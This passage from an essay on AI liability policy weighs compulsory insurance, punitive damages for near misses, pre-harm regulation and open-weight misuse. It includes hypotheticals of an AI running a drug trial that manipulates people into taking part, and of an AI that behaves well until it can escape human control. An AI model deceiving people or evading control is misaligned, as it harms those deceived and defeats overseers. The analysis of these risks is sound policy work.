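Compulsory insurance could work well for a small company. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million has a 1 per cent chance of causing $400 million of harm. The expected harm is $4 million, but the start-up's expected loss is only $200,000 because it can lose no more than it is worth. If the law requires full cover and the insurer prices the risk correctly, the premium will be at least $4 million. The start-up then has a good reason to pay for safety, as long as the insurer can recognise the improvement and lowers the premium.

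Insurance would hardly change the expected payment for the trillion-dollar loss. Adding $500 million of cover, roughly the limit that insurers suggested to Trout, would raise it from $50 million to $50.5 million.

### Punishing near misses

Weil's most original proposal is to make the developer pay before a catastrophe happens. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the developer released a system that will deceive people to achieve its goals. Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that such a system might have caused.

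Whether this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. The developer in the example can pay $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss, so punitive damages for near misses must cover the other $950 billion. The damages for each near miss would be that amount divided by the number of near misses.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Punitive damages for each near miss | Can the developer pay? |
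|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $950 million | Yes |
| 100 | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| 10 | $95 billion | No |

Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. An AI system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control might not produce any.

A court would also need to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. If a jury thought that one in 10,000 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would lead to a trillion-dollar disaster, it would award about $100 million in punitive damages. If it thought that one in 100 would, it would award about $10 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these estimates. Existing law also generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil admits that legislatures are more likely than courts to remove that requirement.

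A developer facing such awards might also prevent or hide the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its models to avoid small, visible thefts but leave their underlying tendency to deceive unchanged. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. This is a serious problem because the public depends on these companies to find those dangers.

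### Rules before the harm

Regulators can require a developer to take a $200 million precaution even if the developer could never pay for the disaster this would prevent. They don't need to prove causation, because no harm has happened yet. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks it is urgent to let government bodies or neutral experts check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

Weil is more sceptical of safety rules, because nobody yet knows which ones would make frontier AI safe, and blames strict rules for almost stopping the growth of nuclear energy. But Weil would consider requiring approval for new models, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, if near misses turn out to be unlikely. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is much more hostile to lawsuits and would let companies and their customers divide most risks by contract. It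 also concludes that liability only weakly deters catastrophes, and suggests technical standards or shared insurance for them. Even for smaller harms, dividing risks by contract leaves out bystanders, because a contract cannot bind someone who never signed it.

Some members of Congress are working on rules of this kind. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes a draft that would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have introduced part of it as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were pressing for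 a vote in September.

An audit is useful only if the auditor knows what to look for and someone acts on the result. Liability can put some additional pressure on developers where the rules are incomplete, because a developer that has passed every test could still lose up to $50 billion.

### Misuse and models that anyone can copy

Strict liability is hardest to justify when someone else chooses to do the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals money from a crypto wallet. The developer helped cause the theft, but few people would want it to pay because its model taught well. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university could have prevented that mistake more easily than the developer could.

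A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block users. It loses that control if it makes the model open-weight by publishing the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the model's release. If a small company that had never trained a frontier model removed the safeguards from one, and a criminal used the result to shut down a power grid, the bill would exempt the company. The company and the criminal could still be liable under other laws, but neither could pay for much of the damage. The original developer would be liable for all of it, although its last chance to prevent the attack was when it decided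 to release the model.

That may be a good reason to make the developer consider the whole risk before releasing the model. But open-weight models also let independent researchers study safety, help defenders find security flaws and give customers an alternative to a few large companies. The developer earns little from these benefits, so strict liability could prevent a useful release like model B in the earlier table. The five-year limit makes the developer's exposure easier to predict, but an attack in the sixth year could be just as foreseeable as one in the fifth.

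Causation will also become harder to prove as similar models spread. The developer could argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model, so its own release was not a but-for cause of the attack. Strict liability would not settle that argument. Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024) gives an example that would be even harder to address through a lawsuit. A company publishes information that helps its rivals catch up, the leading laboratories hurry in response, and one of them releases an unsafe model. The first company made the accident more likely, but no court could realistically make it pay.

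A foreign developer may also have no assets in the country where its model does harm. If strict liability led American companies to stop releasing open-weight models, a criminal could use a foreign one, and the victims might win a judgment they could not enforce. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but these would help only if the developer's country signed.
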